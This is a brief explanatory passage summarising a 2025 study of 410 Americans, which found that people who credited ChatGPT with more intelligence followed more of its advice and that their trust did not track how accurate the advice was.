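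How much people trust an AI depends partly on what kind of mind they think it has. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans what mental capacities ChatGPT has and gave them advice that supposedly came from it. People who credited it with more intelligence took more of the advice, while those who credited it with more feelings took slightly less. Neither belief depended on the quality of the advice, which varied between participants. Those who got more accurate advice didn't rate ChatGPT as more intelligent or follow it more often.
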